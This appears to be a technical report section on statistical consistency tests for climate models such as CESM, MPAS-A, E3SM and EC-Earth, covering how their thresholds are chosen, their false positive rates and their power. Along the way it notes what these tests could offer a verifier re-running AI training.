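The short consistency test for CESM uses nine time steps, 50 principal components, a limit of two standard deviations and a reference ensemble of 350 runs. Its developers chose these values by experimenting with one version of one model, sometimes in what Price-Broncucia and colleagues call a "fairly ad hoc way". Other modelling groups had not adopted the test, partly because nobody had explained how to find suitable values for a different model. A verifier who wanted to try it on AI training would have the same difficulty.

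Price-Broncucia and colleagues replaced the trial and error with a procedure that a developer follows once for each model. They applied it to MPAS-A, an atmosphere model that divides the globe into an irregular mesh instead of a regular grid, and to version 2.3 of CESM. CESM's atmosphere model had grown from 108 usable output variables to 275 since Milroy and colleagues designed the nine-step test. The procedure keeps the decision rule from 2015, including the three new runs. The developer has to choose the length of the runs, the number of PCs, the width of the acceptance region and the size of the ensemble.

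To make these choices, the developer first runs a trial ensemble, using a rule of thumb of ten runs for every output variable. MPAS-A writes out more than 100 variables, but many never change, such as the area of each cell, and others are calculated only for output and do not affect the simulation. Price-Broncucia and colleagues excluded both kinds, which left 43 variables and a trial ensemble of 430 runs. They started every run from the end of a one-day simulation because the model's developers advised that rain, snow and cloud ice need time to settle into a realistic pattern.

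### How long to run the model

At the first time step, the runs differ only by a tiny change in temperature. Over the next few steps the change spreads to winds, clouds and rain, and the global average of each variable begins to vary from run to run. Once many partly independent differences contribute to an average, the central limit theorem implies that its values across the ensemble should be close to a normal distribution, an assumption the acceptance region relies on.

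Price-Broncucia and colleagues therefore check each variable at each step with the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard way to check whether a sample could have come from a normal distribution. They count the variables that fail at the 5 per cent level and choose the step at which the count stops falling. In MPAS-A this happened after about 12 steps, or two and a half simulated hours. Air temperature two metres above the ground looked normally distributed well before then, while accumulated snow took nearly all 12 steps, perhaps because its link to the original change in temperature is less direct.

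A referee pointed out that with 43 variables, the chance of at least one failing by luck is about 89 per cent at every step. In *Response to referee comments and updates for manuscript*, Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues answered that they don't need every variable to pass. They look for the point where the number of failing variables levels off, since about two would still fail by luck alone.

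That is a reasonable answer, but "levels off" has no numerical definition. The count for CESM 2.3 was noisier, and Price-Broncucia and colleagues chose seven steps over five mainly because two more steps take little computing time. They considered only odd-numbered steps because the model doesn't calculate some variables on even ones. The criterion also tests only whether a disturbance in temperature has reached the other variables. A slow fault, such as the altered soil drainage, may take longer to reach them.

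### How many components to keep

The test software automatically removes variables that would break the PC calculation: those that are constant or nearly so, take only whole-number values, or are exact linear combinations of others. It keeps variables that are merely similar, and MPAS-A has 13 pairs with correlations above 0.75, including some of its temperature measures. To see whether such pairs caused false alarms, Price-Broncucia and colleagues drew 100 random ensembles of 200 runs from the trial ensemble, tested 100 groups of three other runs against each, and traced every PC that fell outside its region back to the variables behind it. All 43 variables contributed about equally to these deviations.

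They then keep just enough PCs to account for 95 per cent of the variance in the ensemble, which is 26 of 43 for MPAS-A and 130 of 275 for CESM 2.3.

This rule gives a reason for a number that Baker and colleagues had tuned by hand. But it would still pass the warm, dry year in the earlier two-variable example, because it would keep only the first of the two PCs.

One of the 2024 referees had the opposite worry, that many of the 130 PCs must contain only noise. The authors agreed that some do, but argued that if most of the extra PCs were noise, they couldn't have achieved a false positive rate of about 0.5 per cent. But the low rate doesn't show this, because a PC that contains only noise will still produce few false alarms if the ensemble gives a good estimate of its spread. The drawback of useless PCs is that each one gives a correct run another chance to fail, which forces the developer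 to widen the acceptance region for all the PCs.

### Calculating the false positive rate

The size of that cost follows from the decision rule. Hammerling and colleagues treat the rule as a chain of random events, starting with a single score. If scores follow a normal distribution and the acceptance region extends m standard deviations either side of the mean, the chance that one score from a correct run falls outside is

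r = 2Φ(−m)

where Φ(−m) is the probability that a normal variable lies more than m standard deviations below its mean. The factor of 2 covers both sides. For m = 2, r is 0.0455.

A PC counts as failing if its score falls outside in at least two of the three runs. There are three ways to choose which two runs fall outside while the third stays inside, and one way for all three to fall outside, so the probability is

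p = 3r²(1 − r) + r³

which is about 0.006 for m = 2. With N components, the number that fail follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a heavily biased coin. The configuration passes if zero, one or two of them fail, so the false positive rate is

FPR = 1 − Σ C(N,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1 and 2

where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k components out of N.

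| Components (N) | Limit (m) | r | p | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 2.00 | 4.55% | 0.60% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 2.00 | 4.55% | 0.60% | 0.35% |
| 130 | 2.00 | 4.55% | 0.60% | 4.4% |
| 130 | 2.24 | 2.51% | 0.19% | 0.2% |

The false alarm rate rises steeply with the number of PCs because a failure takes three bad PCs. While Np is small, the rate is roughly (Np)³/6, so doubling the number of PCs makes false alarms about eight times as common. If CESM's developers had moved to 130 PCs and kept the old limit, about one correct port in 23 would have failed even under ideal conditions. Widening the region to 2.24 standard deviations solves this and makes the test only slightly less sensitive. A change that shifts a PC by three standard deviations puts a run outside the old limit 84 per cent of the time and outside the new one 78 per cent.

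The formula assumes that the scores are normally distributed, that the three runs are independent, and that the ensemble gives the true mean and variance of every PC. It also assumes that the PCs are independent. They are uncorrelated across the ensemble by construction, but this guarantees independence only if the scores are jointly normal.

### Why small ensembles raise the real rate

The assumption about variances causes the most trouble in practice. The first PCs are the combinations of variables that vary most among the runs in the ensemble, and the last PCs are those that vary least. Because the calculation picks these combinations using one particular set of runs, it overestimates the spread on the first PCs and underestimates it on the last. New runs therefore vary less than expected on the first PCs and more than expected on the last.

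A formula from 1956 by the statistician D. N. Lawley, which Price-Broncucia and colleagues use, gives the average size of the error. If PC i has true variance λᵢ, its estimated variance lᵢ from an ensemble of n runs is on average

E(lᵢ) ≈ λᵢ [1 + (1/n) Σ λⱼ / (λᵢ − λⱼ)]

where the sum covers all the other PCs. For the largest PC every term is positive, so the estimate is too high. For the smallest every term is negative, so it is too low.

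As an invented example, suppose a model has 50 PCs with true variances of 50, 49, 48 and so on down to 1, and a developer estimates them from 200 runs. The formula predicts that the estimate of the smallest variance will be about 27 per cent too low, which makes the estimated standard deviation about 14 per cent too low. A limit set at two estimated standard deviations is then only 1.71 true standard deviations from the mean. The chance that a correct run falls outside the limit on that PC rises from 4.6 to 8.7 per cent, and the chance that the PC fails in at least two of three runs rises from 0.6 to 2.1 per cent. With 2,000 runs, the estimate of the variance would be less than 3 per cent too low.

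A small ensemble can make the test worse in two ways at once, because the errors at the two ends don't cancel. Where the estimate is too low, the test fails runs that should pass, and where it is too high, the test can miss a real change. A small ensemble also makes the 95 per cent rule keep too few PCs, because the first ones seem to account for more of the variance than they do.

Subtracting the expected error doesn't work well, because the actual errors in any one ensemble vary widely around the average. Statisticians on the team tried other estimators, which reduced the bias on average but made the estimates for individual PCs too uncertain. In a second report in 2024, Molinari and colleagues proposed estimating the correlations between variables by "hard thresholding", which sets weak correlations to zero. They also found that errors in the estimated variances caused a counterintuitive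 effect of ensemble size on the test's power. Such an effect could arise if a small ensemble made the acceptance regions too narrow, since the test would then fail more runs of every kind and seem better at detecting faulty ones.

Price-Broncucia and colleagues use more runs. Like Milroy and colleagues, they draw ensembles of different sizes from a larger set and test the remaining runs against them. They do this 10,000 times at each size and choose a size at which no more than about 0.5 per cent of the tests fail.

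### The thresholds for two models

| | CESM in 2018 | MPAS-A | CESM 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output variables used | 108 | 43 | 275 |
| Time steps | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| Components | 50 | 26 | 130 |
| Limit in standard deviations | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| Runs in the ensemble | 350 | 200 | 1,800 |

For MPAS-A, 200 runs were enough to determine the number of PCs and bring the measured false positive rate below 0.5 per cent. Together, the runs cover only about 20 simulated days.

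CESM 2.3 needed far more runs. The number of PCs settled at 130 only with about 1,450 runs, and the false positive rate fell to about 0.5 per cent only with 1,800. Price-Broncucia and colleagues had chosen the limit of 2.24 to give a theoretical rate of 0.2 per cent because they expected the real rate to be higher. With 1,800 runs, the real rate was still more than twice the theoretical one.

To find out whether each grid resolution needs its own thresholds, they repeated the procedure with grid cells about 1° across instead of 2°. This required 133 PCs instead of 130, and the false positive rate with the original settings was 0.6 per cent. They judged the difference small enough to use one set of thresholds for both resolutions. In an earlier round of the same work, presented in *Methods and Tools for the Application of the UF-ECT*, Price-Broncucia, Baker and Hammerling arrived at 128 PCs,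 a limit of 2.23 and 1,650 runs. The procedure evidently doesn't give one exact answer, though the limits and numbers of PCs hardly differed.

Moving the reference configuration to a new computer requires a new ensemble but not new thresholds. Adding a lot of new physics may require both. Altuntas and colleagues point out that comparing results statistically with old ones is appropriate only for changes that shouldn't affect the scientific conclusions. A new physical process is meant to change the results, so an ensemble from the old model can't show whether the programmers added it correctly.

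pyCECT's *Overview* says that the software now includes examples of the setup procedure for people who want to test their own models. MPAS-A's code doesn't yet come with a ready-made summary of an accepted ensemble, as CESM's does, so its users have to build one before they can test anything. The instructions for running the test describe MPAS-A runs of typically 18 steps instead of 12, and they tell users of older CESM output to set 50 PCs and a limit of 2.0 by hand, according to pyCECT.

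### How small a change the test can detect

After fixing the thresholds, Price-Broncucia and colleagues tried five changes to MPAS-A that should have affected only rounding. They switched from the Intel compiler to GNU's, used 96 processor cores instead of 36, lowered the compiler's optimization level, reordered some operations in the convection code, and moved the model to another supercomputer with FMA turned off. They made 30 runs with each change, and the exhaustive failure rates ranged from 0.10 to 0.44 per cent. All were below the target of 0.5 per cent but above the 0.05 per cent that the formula gives for 26 PCs.

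They then measured how the failure rate depends on the size of a real change, which Baker and colleagues had not done. They took four of the model's settings and raised and lowered each by 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent. Two of the settings control how the model damps vertical motion near its top, so that waves don't reflect off the artificial upper boundary. The third affects how the model calculates the movement of air from cell to cell, and the fourth keeps its calculation of sound waves stable.

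| Setting | Default | Values 10 per cent away | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest damping at the model top | 0.2 | 0.18 and 0.22 | 100% for both |
| Height at which damping begins | 22,000 m | 19,800 m and 24,200 m | 100% for both |
| Coefficient for the movement of air between cells | 0.25 | 0.225 and 0.275 | 100% for both |
| Coefficient for sound waves | 0.1 | 0.09 and 0.11 | 100% for both |

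The test generally began to detect changes of between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on the setting. For the height at which damping begins, however, it detected a change of only 0.1 per cent, or 22 metres.

This sensitivity surprised some of the people who developed the method, because the test discards so much information. MPAS-A has 40,962 columns of air and 55 levels, so averaging reduces more than two million values of a variable to one. One referee suggested adding a few measures of spatial pattern, such as separate temperatures for the tropics and the middle latitudes. The team thought this might help developers trace the cause of a failure, but said that realistic changes nearly always show up in the global averages anyway. They explained that an accurate estimate of the spread reveals very small shifts, that the PCs also respond to relationships between variables, and that only three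 PCs need to fail.

The figures are better evidence of the test's power than the ten failures out of 11 in 2015, but they cover a narrow range of faults. All four settings control the numerical treatment of air motion, which affects the simulation from the start. None resembles the slow changes to soil drainage or Arctic reflectivity that Milroy and colleagues had designed to go undetected by the nine-step test. A verifier couldn't assume from these results that every 10 per cent change to a training run would be detectable.

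A failure also does not show that a change matters. Nobody has established that moving the damping layer by 22 metres affects the climate. Price-Broncucia and colleagues note that FMA, which affects only rounding, can alter the output as much as changing a scientific setting by 1 to 10 per cent.

### An off-by-one error

Settings are easy to vary, but programmers more often make mistakes while rewriting code. Price-Broncucia and colleagues tested such a mistake in the part of MPAS-A that smooths the wind near the top of the model. The strength of the smoothing in each layer depends on the eddy viscosity, which the code keeps from falling below a minimum in the top three layers. The minimum is a constant µ in the top layer, two thirds of µ in the second and one third of µ in the third.

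The original code contains a separate line for each layer. Suppose a programmer wants to apply the minimum to any number of layers. If the model has L layers, numbered from the ground up, and the minimum applies to the top F of them, a single formula gives the minimum for layer i:

(1 − (L − i)/F) × µ

With F = 3 this matches the original code exactly, at least on paper. An off-by-one error, in which a programmer miscounts by one, might turn it into

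(1 − (L − i + 1)/F) × µ

| Layer | Original | Correct rewrite | Faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | µ | µ | ⅔ µ |
| Second | ⅔ µ | ⅔ µ | ⅓ µ |
| Third | ⅓ µ | ⅓ µ | 0 |

The correct version did not give bit-for-bit identical output, even with compiler optimization turned off, so the developers could not use an exact match to accept it and reject the faulty one. Price-Broncucia and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in the order of operations. In double precision, for example, 1 − 1/3 comes out as 0.66666666666666674 and 2/3 as 0.66666666666666663.

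A developer might next measure how far each version departs from the original. Price-Broncucia and colleagues did this after 30 time steps, or six simulated hours.

| Difference from the original code | Correct rewrite | Faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal wind, RMS (m/s) | 0.12430 | 0.12436 |
| Vertical wind, RMS (m/s) | 0.00620 | 0.00630 |
| Horizontal wind, largest at any point (m/s) | 8.37 | 10.84 |
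| Vertical wind, largest at any point (m/s) | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The RMS differences are almost the same for the correct and faulty versions. Maps don't help much either. In a talk, *The UF-ECT*, Price-Broncucia (2024) showed maps of the differences for the two versions side by side, and their magnitudes were very similar. The largest differences at any point vary more between the versions, and for vertical wind the faulty version's is nearly twice the correct one's. But with only one comparison of each kind, a developer can't tell how much the largest difference varies between correct versions. Finding out would take an ensemble of many correct runs.

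The consistency test's exhaustive failure rate was 0.22 per cent for the correct rewrite and 100 per cent for the faulty one. Part of the test's advantage may come from using output from the twelfth step, when rounding differences have had less time to grow than by the thirtieth. Averaging over the globe probably helps too, because rounding effects largely cancel, while the error weakens the minimum in every column.

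CESM's developers have since used the test to catch similar mistakes made while rewriting code for GPUs. The example is also relevant to the distance tolerance in *Proof-of-Learning*. RMS difference is the same type of distance, and no choice of tolerance would have helped much here, because the correct and faulty versions were almost equally far from the original.

### Why single precision remains untested

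Price-Broncucia and colleagues also asked what would happen if all of MPAS-A ran in single precision, which takes half the memory and is often faster. Developers of both MPAS-A and CESM expected such a change to fail the test. The routine that had passed earlier tests after being rewritten in single precision was a small part of CESM, and the rest of that model had stayed in double precision.

The slides by Price-Broncucia, Baker and Hammerling list a failure rate of 100 per cent, but the team later discovered that their 30 single-precision runs were identical. At ordinary air temperatures, neighbouring single-precision numbers are more than 10⁻⁵ K apart, so rounding erased the 10⁻¹⁴ perturbations. The team removed the result before publication and explained why in their reply to the referees.

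The false positive rate assumes that runs are independent, which identical runs are not. If the three runs are copies, a PC that falls outside in one falls outside in all three, so the configuration fails whenever a single run has three PCs outside. Under ideal conditions, a correct configuration of MPAS-A would then fail about 11 per cent of the time instead of 0.05 per cent. The exhaustive failure rate also becomes useless, because all 4,060 tests give the same result. The team did find that the one distinct run lay outside the accepted distribution, which is some evidence of a real change, but from only one run.

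A larger perturbation would not be rounded away in single precision. For a fair comparison, however, the developers would have to build the reference ensemble with the same larger perturbation, so its runs would start further apart. They might then have to choose the run length and the other thresholds again. Price-Broncucia and colleagues leave open how to test a configuration that uses lower precision than the ensemble.

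Even if someone solves the problem of perturbations, lower precision may not be harmless. *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision* (Ah-Weng and Coveney, 2026) studies four simple chaotic systems, each of which repeatedly applies a formula to a number between 0 and 1. A computer can store only finitely many such numbers, and rounding sometimes sends two different ones to the same result, after which the two runs stay identical. For one of the systems, the logistic map x → 4x(1 − x), single precision allows about 1.07 billion starting values, but fewer than a million values were still reachable after 100 steps. With 11 significant binary digits, as in the common 16-bit format, only 125 were left.

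As fewer values remain reachable, averages over the run can drift away from the correct ones, often sooner at lower precision. A longer run can therefore give a worse estimate than a shorter one. Rounding up or down at random, with the closer stored number more likely to be chosen, delayed the drift in some cases and left others badly biased. These results mean that a failed test of a single-precision model could reflect a real distortion. They don't show that a single-precision atmosphere model would go wrong within hours or even years, because a climate model tracks millions of numbers instead of one and has far more possible states.

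AI hardware is increasingly designed for number formats with even fewer digits than single precision. A verifier building an ensemble of re-runs in such a format must make each perturbation large enough that rounding doesn't erase it, and should check that the runs differ before counting them as separate evidence.

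## Comparing two full ensembles: the E3SM and EC-Earth models

CESM's test compares three new runs with a large stored ensemble. Three runs can show that a new configuration gives unusual results, but they give little idea of how much its results vary. The developers of E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model, instead make a 30-run ensemble of each configuration and use a two-sample test to check whether both ensembles could have come from the same distribution.

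E3SM's testing software compares two ensembles every night, as Kelleher and Mahajan (2026) describe in *Enhanced climate reproducibility testing with false discovery rate correction*. One ensemble is a baseline, which the developers replace whenever scientists approve a change that alters the model's climate. The other is new each night. The runs use grid cells about 7.5° across, far larger than the cells scientists use for research, and each run covers 14 simulated months. The software discards the first two months, while the model settles, and averages 120 output variables over the remaining year and over the globe.

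### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

For each variable, the software applies the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) test. Let F(x) be the share of an ensemble's runs with a value no greater than x. The test finds the largest gap between the two ensembles' shares:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

Suppose five old runs have average temperatures of 14.1, 14.2, 14.3, 14.5 and 14.6 °C, and five new runs have 14.4, 14.7, 14.8, 14.9 and 15.0 °C.

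| Temperature x (°C) | Old runs at or below x | New runs at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 14.4 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 14.5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 14.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 14.7 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.6 |

The largest gap is 0.8. If the change had no effect, the labels "old" and "new" would be arbitrary, and there are 252 ways to label five of the ten values as old. Twenty of them give a gap of at least 0.8, so the probability of such a gap by chance, the p-value, is 20/252, or 7.9 per cent, which isn't significant at the 5 per cent level. If all five new values had been higher than all five old ones, the p-value would have been 2/252, or 0.8 per cent.

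With more runs, smaller gaps become significant. With 30 runs in each ensemble, a gap of 11/30 is enough. Unlike CESM's acceptance region, the test doesn't assume a normal distribution, and it can detect a change in a variable's spread as well as in its average.

### Counting the variables that differ

When nothing has changed, a gap of at least 11/30 occurs 3.5 per cent of the time, so about four of the 120 variables should differ significantly by chance. The count would rarely exceed eight if the variables were independent, but related variables tend to fail together, which makes high counts more common.

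E3SM's developers therefore measured how high the count could go by chance. They drew two groups of 30 at random from 150 runs of a single configuration, counted the variables that differed significantly between the groups, and repeated this 500 times. They set the limit at 13, which the count should exceed in about 5 per cent of comparisons between equivalent ensembles.

Large changes far exceed this limit. In one example from Mahajan, Kennedy and colleagues' *Machine Learning Approaches to Ensure Statistical Reproducibility of ESM Simulations*, raising the rate at which deep convection over the ocean turns cloud water into rain from 0.007 to 0.045 made 119 of 158 variables differ. The team also used the test when it moved E3SM from the supercomputer Edison to its successor, Cori. The port passed this test and E3SM's two shorter ones, and the team concluded that it could finish a set of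 simulations for an international project on Cori.

The method can also detect overly aggressive compiler settings. In *Exploring an Ensemble-Based Approach to Atmospheric Climate Modeling and Testing at Scale*, Mahajan, Gaddis and colleagues (2017) found that an aggressive optimization setting changed the distributions of the yearly averages, while a cautious one did not. Extremes were a less sensitive measure, as the hottest days and heaviest rain did not differ significantly between the aggressive and default settings.

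### Testing all the variables at once

Counting treats each variable separately, so it could miss a change in the relationships between variables, such as the warm, dry year in the earlier example. A multivariate test treats each run as a single point whose coordinates are all its variables. The energy test compares distances between these points:

e = [nm / (n + m)] × (2A − B − C)

Here n and m are the numbers of runs in the two ensembles. A is the average distance between a run from one ensemble and a run from the other, and B and C are the average distances within each ensemble. If both ensembles have the same distribution, runs from different ensembles should be about as far apart as runs from the same one, and e should be small. To set a threshold for e, the tester shuffles the runs between the two groups many times and recalculates e each time. The kernel test works similarly, but replaces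 distance with a similarity score that falls as the distance between two runs grows.

*A multivariate approach to ensure statistical reproducibility of climate model simulations* (2019) introduced tests of this kind to climate modelling. Mahajan's team changed model settings in small steps to compare the energy and kernel tests with the counting rule. The counting rule was the most powerful, reliably detecting smaller changes than the other two. This may be because a distance calculated from all the variables includes noise from the many that a small change barely affects.

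### Correcting for many tests

The counting rule allows for the false positives that come from testing many variables. If a tester makes m independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95ᵐ

which is 49 per cent for 13 variables and 99.8 per cent for 120. Allowing up to 13 significant variables solves this, but the limit comes from a large set of runs, and developers may need to repeat that work after a major change to the model. The rule also ignores the size of each difference. A variable with a p-value of one in a billion counts the same as one with a p-value of 4 per cent, a weakness that a referee had criticized in CESM's rule for counting principal components.

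The simplest alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 120 variables, each would need a p-value below 0.05/120, or about 0.04 per cent, to count as significantly different. This keeps false positives rare but can miss moderate changes in many variables.

Kelleher and Mahajan use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the variables that a test flags. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with

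q × i / m

where q is the chosen rate, here 5 per cent. It finds the last p-value within its limit, then flags that variable and every variable before it. An invented list of ten p-values shows how this works.

| Position | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.005 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
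| 5 | 0.040 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7–10 | 0.350 or more | 0.035–0.050 | No | No |

Without a correction, five variables would be significant. Bonferroni would flag none, because its limit is 0.005 for every variable. Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. The first is above its own limit but is included because variables later in the order are within theirs. Benjamini–Hochberg would have flagged none if the three smallest p-values had been 0.012, 0.031 and 0.044, and the rest above 0.05.

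The new configuration fails if the method flags even one variable. When nothing has changed, every flag is a false positive, so controlling the false discovery rate at 5 per cent also limits the chance of any flag to 5 per cent. The original proof that the method controls this rate assumed independent tests, but tests on different climate variables aren't independent. Later work showed that strict independence isn't necessary, but Kelleher and Mahajan still checked the false positive rate on real runs.

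With 120 variables and 30 runs on each side, a gap of at least 16/30 in a single variable fails the configuration. Smaller gaps count only if enough other variables also have low p-values.

### What the correction changed

To compare the corrected test with the counting rule, Kelleher and Mahajan made 17 ensembles of 120 runs each. One was a control for the newer version of E3SM, fourteen had one of three settings changed by 0.5 to 50 per cent, and two had different compiler options. They drew pairs of 30-run groups from within each ensemble and found that the old limit should be lowered from 13 to 11.

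The false positive rates came from the same kind of draws. The counting rule failed 4.8 per cent of equivalent pairs on average, close to the intended 5 per cent, partly because its limit was set using the same runs. The corrected test, which needs no calibrated limit, failed 3.3 per cent.

In nightly use, the counting rule had seemed to exceed its nominal false positive rate. Over 53 nights of testing in autumn 2024, the model's output stayed bit-for-bit identical, so every failure was a false positive. The counting rule failed on four nights (7.5 per cent) and the corrected test on one (1.9 per cent). The corrected test's failure came from a single variable, a measure of organic aerosol, on a night when the counting rule passed.

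These nightly figures are weak evidence that the correction reduces false positives. If the true rate were 5 per cent and the nights were independent, four or more failures would occur about 27 per cent of the time. Nights that share a baseline also aren't fully independent, since an unusual baseline makes failures more likely on all of them. The random draws are stronger evidence, though they show a smaller improvement.

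Kelleher and Mahajan also measured power, by comparing 30 control runs with 30 altered ones 1,000 times for each change.

| Setting | Change | Detected by counting rule | Detected with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag from air flowing over mountains | 1% | 3–4% | 3–4% |
| | 10% | about 6% | about 8% |
| | 40% | over 90% | over 90% |
| Damping of vertical turbulence | 1% | 3–4% | 3–4% |
| | 5% | over 80% | over 90% |
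| | 10% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Conversion of cloud water to rain over ocean | 0.5% | 6–7% | 6–7% |

Detection rates of 3 to 8 per cent are little better than chance, so a 10 per cent change to mountain drag would usually go unnoticed. The correction generally increased power for the turbulence and rain settings, but for mountain drag it made little difference to the K–S test and sometimes reduced its power. The corrected method worked better with two other tests that compare distributions, Mann–Whitney and Cramér–von Mises.

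Kelleher and Mahajan suggest that developers use these results to interpret a pass. If a new version passes with 30 runs, its effect is probably smaller than that of a 5 per cent change in the turbulence setting. Even so, a pass is informative only about changes large enough to move the yearly global averages.

The test has caught real mistakes in two changes to the model's chemistry, one involving reactions in cloud water and the other involving ozone. Developers didn't expect either change to alter the climate, but both failed the test with and without the correction. The first had altered how clouds interact with aerosols, and the second had raised ozone levels in the lower atmosphere. The developers withdrew both changes and reworked them.

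Nearly all this evidence comes from the coarse version of the model. In the only trial at a normal research resolution, with cells about 1° across, the corrected K–S test flagged 22 variables after a 5 per cent change to the turbulence setting. Kelleher and Mahajan suggest using the method on AI-based climate models, but they haven't yet tried it.

### EC-Earth on two machines

The nightly E3SM test simulates the atmosphere for about a year. *Replicability of the EC-Earth3 Earth system model under a change in computing* (Massonnet, Ménégoz and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of whether EC-Earth, a climate model built by a consortium of European institutions, produces the same climate on different computers when its ocean and sea ice are active. The developers made five runs of 20 simulated years on each of two machines, a Cray in Reading and an IBM in Barcelona, with greenhouse gases and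 other outside influences held at pre-industrial levels. The five runs on each machine started with sea surface temperatures that differed by random changes of about 10⁻⁴ °C, and each run had a partner on the other machine with the same starting state.

The team measured how far each run was from observations, so that regional differences wouldn't cancel out. For each of 13 variables, they compared the 20-year average with observations at every grid point, averaged the differences over the globe and scaled the result. The observations served only as a fixed reference, since the team didn't expect a pre-industrial simulation to match modern data. One drawback is that two runs can be equally far from the observations while differing from each other.

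They then applied the K–S test to each variable, using five values from each machine. The results differed significantly between machines for four of the 13 variables in version 3.1 of the model and for none in version 3.2.

With five runs per machine, the test is crude. The exact p-value drops from 7.9 per cent for a gap of 0.8 to 0.8 per cent for complete separation, with no value between them, so no cut-off gives a false positive rate of 5 per cent. In the team's simulations, the test detected a difference of two standard deviations about 80 per cent of the time. That matches the rate expected from a cut-off of 0.8, which common approximate formulas treat as significant at the 5 per cent level. With that cut-off, the true false positive rate would be nearly 8 per cent per variable, or about one false positive on average across 13 variables. Requiring complete separation would avoid most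 of these false positives, but it would detect the same difference only about 38 per cent of the time.

Significant differences in four of 13 variables are therefore suggestive but not conclusive, especially since the variables are related. The size and location of the differences are stronger evidence. The differences were concentrated around Antarctica, where average September sea ice extent differed between the machines by more than twice the range among runs on either one. Sea surface salinity there already differed on the first simulated day, in bands that followed the model's grid.

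Massonnet and colleagues suspected a bug in the code that adds fresh water from rivers and land to the ocean. They thought a programmer had failed to declare an array properly, so each compiler filled it with its own default values. The saltiness of surface water affects how readily the ocean mixes, and therefore how much sea ice forms. Version 3.1 also wouldn't run with a compiler option that stops the program after errors such as division by zero, so the team had turned that option off.

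The team never confirmed this explanation, and a fault at the coast couldn't explain salinity differences far out at sea on the first day. Version 3.2 also had a newer ocean model and many other changes, so we can't tell from its pass which change mattered. A pass with so few runs also doesn't rule out a moderate difference between the machines. Massonnet and colleagues recommend assuming that a climate model will give different results on a new machine until a test suggests otherwise. The EC-Earth consortium adopted their procedure as its standard test.

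### Many short runs or a few long ones

Each E3SM ensemble consists of 30 runs of 14 months, or 35 simulated years in total, and each EC-Earth ensemble covers 100 simulated years. One run of the coarse E3SM takes about an hour and three quarters on a single node (a unit of a supercomputer with its own processors and memory), so 30 nodes can complete an ensemble in that time.

Short runs also use a large computer more efficiently. To finish a century-long, high-resolution simulation in reasonable time, scientists divide it among so many processors that moving data between them takes at least 40 per cent of the running time, according to the US Department of Energy's *Computational Benefits of an Ensemble-Based Approach to Climate Modeling and Testing* (2015). With many short runs, each processor can simulate a larger part of the globe and spend more of its time calculating.

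But a hundred one-year runs aren't equivalent to one run of a hundred years. In 2017, Mahajan and colleagues compared 65 one-year runs with 65 consecutive years from a single simulation, and 80 of the 158 variables differed significantly, well above the test's limit of about 15. They attributed this mainly to slow natural variations in the atmosphere, which had time to develop in the longer simulation. A developer should therefore compare short runs only with runs of the same length.

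Long runs give slow effects time to appear. Massonnet and colleagues cite work on a French climate model in which some variables took about 70 years to settle within the expected range. Long averages also vary less. If successive years were independent, the standard deviation of a 20-year average would be about 4.5 times smaller than that of a one-year average, so a shift of two standard deviations would be fairly small. The ocean's state carries over from one year to the next, which reduces this benefit.

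A short test of ocean variables might have found the fault in EC-Earth 3.1 without a 20-year simulation, since salinity differed on the first day.

### A stored reference or a fresh pair

CESM's developers do most of their runs in advance. In 2015, they made 151 reference runs, after which each test needed only three more. A two-sample test in the style of E3SM needs 30 runs for the baseline and 30 for every test. From the fifth test onwards, CESM's approach takes fewer runs in total. But Mahajan and colleagues point out that E3SM's climate changes often during development, and each change requires a new baseline. The 30 new runs in each E3SM-style test also reveal changes in spread that three runs could not.

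A developer can also make both ensembles from scratch on the same machine, one with the old code and one with the new. Any fused multiply-add instructions the machine uses then affect both ensembles, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the code.

A verifier of AI training could produce two full ensembles on its own GPUs to measure the effect of a suspected change. It could not test the trainer's report this way, because the trainer normally supplies only one result for each segment. A K–S test comparing that single result with the verifier's re-runs can detect a difference only if the result lies at the extreme edge of the re-runs, and it would need at least 39 re-runs to reach the 5 per cent level.

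## Testing at every grid point: ocean and weather models

CESM's atmosphere tests and E3SM's nightly test reduce each variable to a single global average before comparing runs. Two maps of ocean temperature can have the same average even if one of them puts the warm water in the wrong place, so some developers of ocean and weather models compare runs at every grid point instead.

### What an average hides

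Suppose an ocean model has four cells of equal size. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each cell's temperature across a reference ensemble, along with results from two faulty runs. Each score is the number of standard deviations between a run's value and the ensemble mean.

| Cell | Ensemble mean (°C) | Standard deviation (°C) | Run A (°C) | Score | Run B (°C) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
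| 1 | 26.0 | 0.40 | 26.0 | 0 | 26.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 0.20 | 17.0 | −5 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 0.10 | 11.0 | +10 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.2 | +10 |
| Average | 14.00 | 0.11 | 14.00 | 0 | 14.05 | +0.4 |

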